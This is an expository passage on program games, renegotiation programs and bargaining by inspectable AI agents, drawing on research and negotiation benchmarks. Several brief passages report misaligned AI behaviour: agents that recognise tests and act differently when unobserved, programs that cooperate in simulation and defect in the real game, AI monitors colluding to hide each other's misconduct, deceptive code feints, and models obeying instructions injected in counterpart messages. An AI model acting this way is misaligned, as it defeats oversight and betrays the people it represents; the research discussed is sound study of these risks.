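The first line checks whether the other program's text follows the same template. If it does, the text contains the other party's default program, so the second line can compute the result of running the two defaults against each other. Each program also contains a renegotiation function, which maps every result to one at least as good for both parties. If the default result is efficient, the function has to leave both payoffs unchanged. If it is inefficient, the third line compares the improvements that the two functions return. The programs move to an improvement only if both functions return the same one. Otherwise each program does what it would have done without renegotiating.

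If both renegotiation functions in the Scheduling Game replace a failed meeting with a meeting in the third slot, each party gets 1 instead of 0.

The improvement can be a less destructive conflict rather than a deal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both try to seize control without using the device. Both agents prefer this outcome to the device being set off.

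Two renegotiation programs with the same renegotiation function never leave either party worse off than their default programs would. But a party choosing a program doesn't know what the other will submit, and it might worry that being willing to renegotiate makes it look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under one assumption, a party never expects to lose by putting its default program inside a renegotiation program. There are three cases:

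1. The other program doesn't renegotiate. Both programs then do what they would have done anyway.
2. The other program renegotiates but names a different improvement. Both programs then play the default result.
3. The other program names the same improvement. The party then does at least as well as before.

The first two cases assume that nobody punishes renegotiation. If two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because a renegotiation program behaves just like its default program when no renegotiation happens, so there seems to be no reason to respond to it differently. They also assume that a party that expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

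Programs that compare code can easily violate the first assumption. The even-split program for the $10 game rejects any text different from its own, including a copy of itself inside a renegotiation program. The conditional program in the Scheduling Game gives way only to a program whose code is exactly "always Slot 2". If player 2 puts that code inside a renegotiation program, the code no longer matches, and player 2 gets 0 instead of 3. The assumption holds only if such programs check for a default program inside the renegotiation program and respond to that default.

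### The Pareto meet minimum

Renegotiation fails if the parties name different improvements. Suppose both parties in the $10 game demand $9. If the proposer's program then replaces the failed deal with a 7-3 split and the responder's program replaces it with a 5-5 split, they again get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable results. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient result from the overlap. The parties have little reason to disagree about this rule, because either can offset a change in the rule by changing its set. They must still agree on the same rule, much as they must agree on a programming language.

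Suppose the proposer's program accepts any result that gives the responder at most $1 on average, and the responder's program accepts any result that gives the proposer at most $1 on average. Both programs then accept only results where neither party averages more than $1, and the best of these is $1 each. The programs can reach it by having the proposer offer $5 and the responder accept with probability 1/5. If the responder's program also accepted the 9-1 split, the rule would pick that split instead. The proposer can therefore accept the fallback of $1 each and still get $9 from a responder willing to accept that split.

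The payoff pair that gives each party the least it receives in any efficient outcome is called the Pareto meet minimum. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, it is

(min over E of u₁, min over E of u₂).

In the Scheduling Game, each efficient outcome either gives one party 3 and the other 1 or is a mixture of those two outcomes, so each party's minimum is 1. In the $10 game, each party's worst efficient outcome is the split in which it gets $1.

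| Game | Each party gets if demands clash | Pareto meet minimum for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 |
| $10 game, offers from $1 to $9 | $0 | $1 |
| $10 game, offers from 1 cent to $9.99 | $0 | 1 cent |
| $10 game, offers from $0 to $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Chicken, with 100 points lost in a crash and 1 for swerving alone | −100 | −1 |

If the proposer may offer $0 or $10, the guarantee disappears. Keeping everything and giving everything away are then both efficient, so each party's worst efficient outcome is $0, the same as it gets if the deal fails. The guarantee matters most when a clash is much worse than giving in completely, as it is for the two drivers.

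DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a party never expects to lose by adding certain results to its set. In these results, the party itself gets at least the larger of its Pareto meet minimum and what it would otherwise have received. The other party gets exactly the larger of its own minimum and what it would otherwise have received. When both parties add these results, their sets always overlap, and each gets at least its minimum. Rabin showed in 1991 that talking before a game guarantees players this minimum if they know each other's strategies, but not if their beliefs might be wrong. Renegotiation programs can guarantee it even when the players' beliefs are wrong.

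The added results have to depend on the other party's program. Suppose two programs would otherwise settle on a result giving the proposer an average of $4 and the responder 50 cents. If the proposer's program also accepted $1 each, the shared rule might pick that instead and cost the proposer $3. The proposer's program should therefore accept $1 each only when the proposer would otherwise get $1 or less.

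The argument that this costs no bargaining power is that the other party would gain nothing by refusing. Suppose a responder hopes for $9 and also accepts a fallback that gives the proposer $1. A proposer that would have agreed to the 1-9 split can remove it from its set, but will still get only $1. If the fallback gave the proposer $3 instead, removing the 1-9 split would earn the proposer $2 more. A party that wants to keep its chance of the best split can therefore safely offer the other party as much as that party would get by giving in, but no more.

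The proof also assumes that the other party won't remove results from its set in response to the added ones. If the shared rule gets new options that both parties like at least as much as its previous choice, its new choice must also be no worse for either of them.

### Why the guarantee is no higher

A fallback of $1 each wastes $8 on average, so both parties would gain by renegotiating further. But a party that expects the other to concede has little reason to offer more. If the proposer thinks the responder's program will probably accept a 9-1 split, its best choice may be a set that gives the responder at most $1. If the responder believes the same about the proposer, both end up with $1.

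More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if every round must make both parties better off. Suppose there are ten rounds, and each party expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last one. Each then has reason to concede as little as it can along the way. If each concedes one cent per round, both finish with $1.10. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining games, for any number of rounds and any margin above the minimum, some beliefs leave both parties within that margin. Such an outcome is a subjective equilibrium, like the failed meeting in the Scheduling Game.

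So the result is a guaranteed minimum, and parties with more cautious beliefs may do much better. That minimum is still an improvement for the proposer, which can't guarantee itself anything in the ordinary program game.

### Stepping down until the parties meet

Yudkowsky's 2013 post on fairness includes a procedure that can leave the parties with more than the minimum if their ideas of fairness are not too far apart. Each party makes a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair. Every later outcome is worse for both parties, and the party making the list gives up more than the other. Yudkowsky's example starts at 100 points each, then goes to 98 for the party making the list and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. The parties work down their lists until they reach the same outcome, and get only the minimum if they never do.

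Suppose the responder in the $10 game starts from 5-5 and the proposer from 6-4. At each step, each party lowers its own average by 20 cents and the other's by 10 cents. After ten steps, both lists reach $4 for the proposer and $3 for the responder.

| Split the proposer considers fair | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| 6-4 | $4 | $3 | $3 |
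| 7-3 | $3 | $1 | $6 |

Against this responder, the proposer loses $1 for every extra dollar it claims, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The steps would waste less if each party gave up ten times as much as it took from the other. The second pair would then meet at about $4.89 and $3.89, close to the $5 and $4 in Armstrong's version. But extreme claims are still a problem. With the original steps, two parties that each claimed $7 would run out of money before their lists met, while the renegotiation programs would still give them $1 each.

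These benefits depend on both parties taking part. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the example of an AI system, Clippy, that would rather opt out because it is confident that another system, Friendly, will give in if a costly conflict is possible. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that there won't be such a conflict and may demand more.

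In the $10 game, suppose a proposer demands $9 and thinks the responder will give way 70 percent of the time if there is no procedure. It expects the demand to earn $6.30 on average. Stepping down from its own claim would earn it at most $5 against a responder whose list starts at 5-5, so it opts out.

Friendly could try to prevent this by committing not to demand more if Clippy joins. If the responder in the $10 game still gives way 70 percent of the time, and the proposer gets the guaranteed $1 in the remaining cases, joining earns the proposer $6.60. But if joining makes the responder give way less than about 66 percent of the time, the proposer does better by staying out. The responder has to convince the proposer that its demand would have been the same either way, which is harder than showing what it actually demands. The other party can read the default program inside a renegotiation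 program, but that doesn't show why its owner chose that default.

### Whether a floor encourages larger demands

The owner's reasons matter because a guaranteed minimum makes large demands less risky. If a clash in the earlier $10 version of Chicken gives each party $1 instead of nothing, one party's payoffs become:

| | Other demands $9 | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Demand $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Give way | $1 | $5 |

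Demanding $9 is now never worse than giving way, and it is better if there is any chance the other party gives way. If both parties therefore demand $9, they get $1 each. Without the floor, the equilibrium in which both used the same strategy gave each party $1.80 on average. The floor makes each clash less costly, but the parties can end up poorer because they clash more often. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it compares programs while holding fixed each party's beliefs about the other.

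In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni accepts a related criticism by Lukas Finnveden and says that the program behind the guarantee needs reworking. The program offers the fallback to any program that uses the same procedure, so the other party has little to lose by bargaining harder against it. DiGiovanni suggests offering the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. For instance, a responder's program could refuse the fallback to a proposer that demands $9 from parties that renegotiate and $5 from everyone else. He thinks this repair is probably straightforward but has not formally confirmed that it works.

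The repair also may not stop a party that opts out altogether. Such a party might not study the other's program closely, for fear of being exploited through what it learns. It might check only whether the other renegotiates at all, and demand more if it does. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation would then fail, even though the punishing party did not object to the fallback.

The repair would also miss a party that demands $9 from everyone because it expects most of them to offer a fallback. DiGiovanni separates two conditions that a party might place on its counterpart's demands. Under participation independence, the counterpart demands the same amount whether or not the party takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, the counterpart demands what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the party would not take part. A counterpart that demands 60 percent from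 everybody, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had not expected renegotiation, meets the first condition and fails the second.

The first condition holds automatically when the parties submit renegotiation programs simultaneously, since neither can adjust its default program to the other's choice. DiGiovanni leaves open whether parties should also insist on the second, which is much harder to check because it concerns what the owner would have done with different expectations. A surrogate goal might avoid this difficulty. A party hands its bargaining to a successor that cares about something its owner does not, such as the fate of a worthless object, and that gives in to threats against the object as readily as to threats against what the owner values. A threatener can then target the object, and the owner loses nothing it cares about if the threatener carries out the threat. The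 other side would need to verify only that the successor has this goal. But the order of events may matter, because an owner that already expects the successor to absorb the damage can set higher demands before handing over the bargaining.

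## AI agents whose policies can be inspected

Renegotiation programs, like the other programs described so far, work because each party can read the other's exact code. Parties can rarely inspect an AI agent this completely. An agent that bargains for a person or a company is usually a large language model, which produces text, combined with ordinary software that passes it the other side's messages and carries out its decisions. The other party might see the software, the model, the owner's instructions, or none of these.

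How much an agent gains from being readable depends on how certain its counterpart becomes of what the agent will do. As calculated earlier, a proposer in the $10 game meets a $5 threshold only if it thinks the probability that the responder would refuse a low offer is above 4/9, and a $9 threshold only if it thinks that probability is above 8/9. Some kinds of access can raise this probability further than others.

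### What a counterpart can see

Source code reveals the most when it contains the whole decision rule. A proposer that reads "reject every offer below $5" knows how the responder will answer each of the nine possible offers. More often, an AI agent's code sends the offer to a language model and acts on the reply, which the proposer cannot learn from the code. The code can still reveal part of the policy. If it discards any acceptance of an offer below $5, the proposer knows that such offers will fail, whatever the model writes.

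A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Proving anything about such a large calculation is hard, but a proposer with the weights and the responder's instructions can run a copy of the responder and try all nine offers on it. The copy may answer differently from the original because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, notes that results vary between runs even with fixed random seeds, which are meant to make the random choices repeatable.

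A proposer with a copy of the agent can also search in private for a message that makes the agent give in. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) warn in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that an agent may expose exploitable information if it has to share its source code or all of its weights to prove a single fact about itself.

A counterpart who reads an agent's instructions learns what the owner wants, but the model does not always follow them. Liu told 17 models never to go below a given limit. Depending on the model, between 1 and 26 percent of negotiations still ended in a deal worse than the owner's current limit. The instructions can also reveal too much, because they usually include the owner's limit.

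Test queries show how an agent behaves but not why. In the $10 game, a proposer could try all nine offers, but it would have to repeat them many times if the responder randomizes. Under the acceptance rule with an exponent of 1.01, the responder accepts $1 with probability 55.2 percent, and the offer becomes profitable above 55.6 percent. The proposer would need more than 20,000 test offers to reduce its typical sampling error to the size of that gap. With an exponent of 2, the responder accepts $1 only 31 percent of the time, and a hundred test offers would be enough. A steeper penalty is therefore easier to demonstrate to a counterpart that can't read the code.

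A more serious problem is that the agent might recognize the test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can behave differently in any case outside the test set without the tester noticing. Tests therefore deter bad behavior only if the agent can't tell them apart from a real negotiation. For a similar reason, when programs simulate each other, DiGiovanni and Clifton hide from each program its depth in the chain of simulations. A program with this information could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game.

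Knowing an agent's model family helps least in predicting how it will bargain. Liu tested five models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which revealed their owner's limit to the other side in 2 to 32 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. Further training can also change how a model bargains without changing how it sounds. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model to bargain for profit. In one example, the trained model wrote almost the same pleasantries as the original but made offers beyond the other side's limit.

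### Whether the agent shown is the agent that bargains

Even a perfect reading of one agent is useless if a different one turns up to bargain.

| What the counterpart sees | What it can conclude about future offers | What it still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with the whole decision rule | The answer to every offer, or its exact probability | That this code runs and nothing overrides it |
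| Weights | Likely answers, from running a copy | That the agent uses the same weights, instructions and software |
| Instructions | What the owner wants | Which model receives them, and whether it receives others too |
| Answers to test queries | Behavior in situations like the tests | That the agent can't tell a test from a real negotiation |
| Model family | Rough tendencies at most | Which member of the family it is, and whether anyone has trained it further |

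Two parties can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from its contents. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the agent sending the messages is running that file. The most direct solution is for the counterpart, or a host that both sides trust, to run the agent. Program games assume something like this, since the parties hand over their programs and cannot replace them. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a shared digital ledger, could carry out conditional commitments. Such a contract could easily include a minimum price, but not a large language model.

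Duclaux and colleagues consider the case without any such check. They define a party as having undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other party but makes any move the deviating party chooses. If both parties can do this, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

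In the $10 game, all nine splits are already Nash equilibria, so they all remain equilibria. But the responder's threshold is no longer credible, because the responder could show a program that refuses $1 and then run one that accepts it. A proposer that expects this has no reason to offer more than $1.

### Language models that write and read programs

Access to code helps only if the reader can work out what the code does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read a program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

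The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names. It was still right 84 percent of the time when they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with random text, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40 to 80 percent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

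An accuracy of 88 percent would fall just short of what the responder needs to get $9. If the proposer's reading of a $9 threshold were right 88 percent of the time, and the responder otherwise accepted anything, offering $1 would earn the proposer $1.08 on average, slightly more than the $1 it would keep by offering $9. The same accuracy would be more than enough for a $5 threshold. The comparison is only rough, because the test covered a single, very simple opponent, while a program that reads its counterpart's code may respond differently to every counterpart.

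In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds and could read the other side's program. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the other's previous one and the history of play. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing, in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect colored coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own color but loses 2 points when the other player takes one.

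The agents had one of three sets of instructions. Some simply maximized their score, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and some used deception where it helped. Another language model then classified the strategies:

- The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against the other side's last program and sometimes copied parts of it.
- The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader.
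- The agents that simply maximized their score mixed attack and defense.

The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. All three types did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. By then, the agents had seen how their opponents played and could adapt each new program to the opponent's last one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved toward short programs that reciprocated cooperation. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complicated. One deceptive agent wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

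Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. Cooperation could therefore last among agents that could read each other's code, but it was not guaranteed.

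### Cooperation under partial transparency

Those agents could read each other's programs in full. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency, in which each program receives a list of programs that the other might be, with a probability for each, instead of the other's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, its level of caution.

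For example, suppose a program learns that there is a 60 percent chance its counterpart is DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that the other program will, and a 40 percent chance it is a program that always defects. If the first program's rule is to cooperate with DupocBot but not with defectors, it cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.8. The less cautious program, with α at 0.5, will sometimes cooperate with a defector. Even the version of DupocBot for partial transparency can do this.

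The experiment used eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each party 2 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 points and the other party loses 1. Transparency ran from 0, where a program gets no information about its counterpart, to 1, where it identifies the counterpart exactly. One set of signals depended on how similarly two programs behave, and the other on how similar their code is.

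Full cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold. With α at 0.8 and signals based on behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up there. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution α | Signal | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
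|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similarity of code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Similarity of behavior | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Similarity of behavior | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

Above the threshold, a program that switches to defection changes the information its counterpart gets enough to make the counterpart defect too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Even when programs can read each other fully, there are also equilibria in which they cooperate only some of the time. In one, both programs cooperate in 11 out of 18 cases and each averages 1.5 points.

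The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem, concerning the length of proofs, that determines the outcomes of a few pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always helps in other games. Cooperation between transparent agents can be collusion against others, as when two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct both keep quiet.

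Neither this experiment nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's is about dividing a surplus, so neither shows which of the nine splits the parties in the $10 game would choose.

### Negotiations in which one side's limit is known

Experiments in which AI agents haggle over prices are closer to the $10 game. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which a deal is still as good for it as no deal. The surplus is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's.

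Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range its counterpart's came from. Each model played 80 trials under each condition.

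When these agents bargained, the side whose limit was known got more than half of the surplus, although according to standard theory the side that knows the other's limit should get most of it.

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both limits | Buyer's share when both sides know both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 52% |
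| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 56% |

Two passages in the paper swap the one-sided conditions, which would reverse the finding, but its main results and conclusion support the reading in this table. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side conceded too much in response to its counterpart's ambitious opening offers. It often made misleading claims about its own limit, but these didn't get it a better price. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal.

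Relying on this restraint would be risky. When the researchers trained a small model to maximize its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the average price moved in its favor by about 45 percent of the surplus. Training the seller instead had a similar effect. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. The trained agents also became less honest.

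Liu's benchmark shows how much an agent can lose when the other side knows its limit and fully exploits it. An AI agent negotiates for a person over things like refunds, hospital bills and second-hand goods, against a scripted counterpart. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and never improves on it. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret obtained 70 percent of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit, the agent gained nothing.

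The 17 language models made this mistake unprompted, stating their owner's limit in between 2 and 80 percent of negotiations. In one case, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the deal closed at $145. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

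Liu also edited two models' first messages to include a sentence revealing their limit. The models' share of the available gain fell by 30 and 32 percentage points, counting only negotiations that still ended in a deal and would otherwise have reached one without the limit being revealed. This is a worst case, because real counterparts may exploit the information less ruthlessly. The benchmark leaves out the largest commercial models.

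Some counterparts try to learn an agent's limit by asking for it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes a test in which an agent sells a used car for an asking price of $15,000 and must hide that its owner would take $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would accept. In Liu's benchmark, models revealed the limit or a sensitive fact in 2 to 56 percent of the negotiations in which the other side tried to elicit it.

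There is less evidence from real trades. Liu mentions two pilots by the AI company Anthropic, Project Deal and Project Swap, in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. Model quality affected prices in both, and in Project Deal the employees didn't notice the difference.

### Showing a policy without showing private facts

The acceptance threshold in an agent's policy can differ from its owner's reservation price, which is the worst price at which the owner would still benefit from the deal. In the earlier example of a used car worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, a seller who reveals the $5,000 valuation invites an offer just above that. If the seller instead shows that its agent refuses anything below $6,500, the buyer does best to pay $6,500 and doesn't need to learn the seller's valuation.

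A fixed threshold can lose a sale when the seller doesn't know what the car is worth to the buyer. If the threshold is $6,500, a buyer who values the car at $6,000 will walk away, although any price between $5,000 and $6,000 would benefit both. A policy of splitting the gain evenly would adapt to each buyer, but it needs both reservation prices as inputs, and both sides have reason to misstate theirs. A buyer who values the car at $8,000 could lower the price from $6,500 to $5,500 by claiming to value it at only $6,000.

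Verified disclosure prevents such lies, and people sometimes disclose without any special arrangement. Suppose the seller's reservation price is equally likely to be $5,000, $6,000 or $7,000, and the sale price is halfway between the buyer's $8,000 and the buyer's estimate of the seller's reservation price. If no seller discloses, the buyer estimates $6,000 and pays $7,000. A seller whose reservation price is $7,000 does better to prove it and get $7,500. The buyer then assumes that a silent seller has one of the two lower reservation prices, which average $5,500, and pays $6,750. A seller whose reservation price is $6,000 therefore proves it too and gets $7,000. Only a seller whose reservation price is $5,000 stays silent, so the buyer can infer that reservation price from the silence.

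Economists call this process unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that it can stop if proving one fact exposes another. In their example, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory. The second country has either a strong army or a weak one. If its army is strong, it could prove this by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack.

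For example, suppose that a strong army wins a war with probability 70 percent and a weak one with probability 30 percent, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A weak country then expects to get 20 percent of the territory's value from a war, and a strong one 60 percent. If the first country thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the other's army is strong, it does best to offer 20 percent, even though a strong country would then fight. After an inspection, a strong country would be offered 60 percent, but it would also suffer an attack on its weak point.

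Conditional disclosure solves the problem. The second country admits inspectors only if the first has committed to dividing the territory according to the odds of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. If the second country is strong, it then gets 70 percent without a war and the first gets 30 percent, which is 10 percentage points more for each than it would get by fighting. The first country can't rely on a claim of strength alone, because a weak country would make the same claim.

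DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for agents that can make such commitments. In their basic construction, each agent reveals its private information only to agents whose commitment devices match the agreed set. If one agent submits a different device, the others still share information among themselves, but they tell that agent nothing and punish it. The equilibria cover every feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect under this punishment. Without verified disclosure, an outcome would also have to give no agent a reason to misstate its information.

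They also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program, which occasionally cooperates without checking its counterpart. Their version usually reveals its information only if its counterpart does the same and plays its part in the agreement. When it skips this check, a program that departs from the agreement can learn something it shouldn't, but if the check is skipped rarely enough, the program has little to gain by departing.

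A party may not need conditions if it can prove just the relevant fact. In the war example, it would be enough to verify the army's strength without revealing the weak point. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a bargaining game for AI agents with this kind of limited disclosure, where a verifier confirms that some price would benefit both sides but keeps their exact limits hidden. In the used car example, the two sides would learn that bargaining is worthwhile, but not whether they have $3,000 or $30 to divide.

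### Consequences for someone deploying an agent

An owner takes the greatest risk when the counterpart can read the agent's policy and then choose its own. Before disclosing the policy, the owner therefore has to know whether the agent holds to a firm threshold or would settle for $1, as in some of the earlier one-sided cases.

The safest way to protect a reservation price is to keep it out of the model's instructions. The owner can give the model a target price and let separate software, which the other side never talks to, decide which deals the model may close. The model can't state a limit it was never given, however cleverly the other side asks. The other side might still infer something from the pattern of concessions, which Liu's benchmark doesn't measure.

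The separate software can also contain a readable refusal rule, such as a check that blocks every deal below $6,500. Such a rule is short enough for a counterpart to understand, and it holds even if a message misleads the model. The models in Liu's benchmark followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained them. The published number should be higher than the owner's true limit. If the two are the same, a counterpart that reads the rule can offer exactly that amount, as Liu's script does.

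Liu tested several safeguards on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A software check on binding decisions blocked nearly all deals the owner hadn't authorized, but did nothing to stop the model from giving away information in its messages. A written checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. Instructions taken from Li and Shi's benchmark reduced breaches, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 percent.

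An owner who keeps control of an agent can also weaken its commitments. In Liu's benchmark, an agent can ask its owner to approve a deal, and the owner sometimes changes the agent's threshold partway through. This supervision is sensible, but a counterpart that knows the owner can lower the threshold has reason to hold out until the owner does. One compromise is to let the owner raise the threshold or stop the negotiation, but not lower the threshold until the negotiation is over.

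If both sides follow this advice, their published rules may leave no price that both accept. Suppose the seller's agent refuses anything below $6,500 and the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $6,000. They lose a trade worth $3,000 in total. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one model to bargain for profit in both roles. It closed fewer deals than the untrained model, and when only one side knew both limits, the total gain fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus.

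The agents therefore need a fallback that both can read. Renegotiation is one, but in a simple sale the minimum it guarantees is worth nothing, as in the $10 game when offers can run from $0 to $10. For ordinary sales, the owners could agree in advance that a person will take over the negotiation if there is a clash, or that the agents will apply something like Yudkowsky's acceptance rule to offers outside their published limits.
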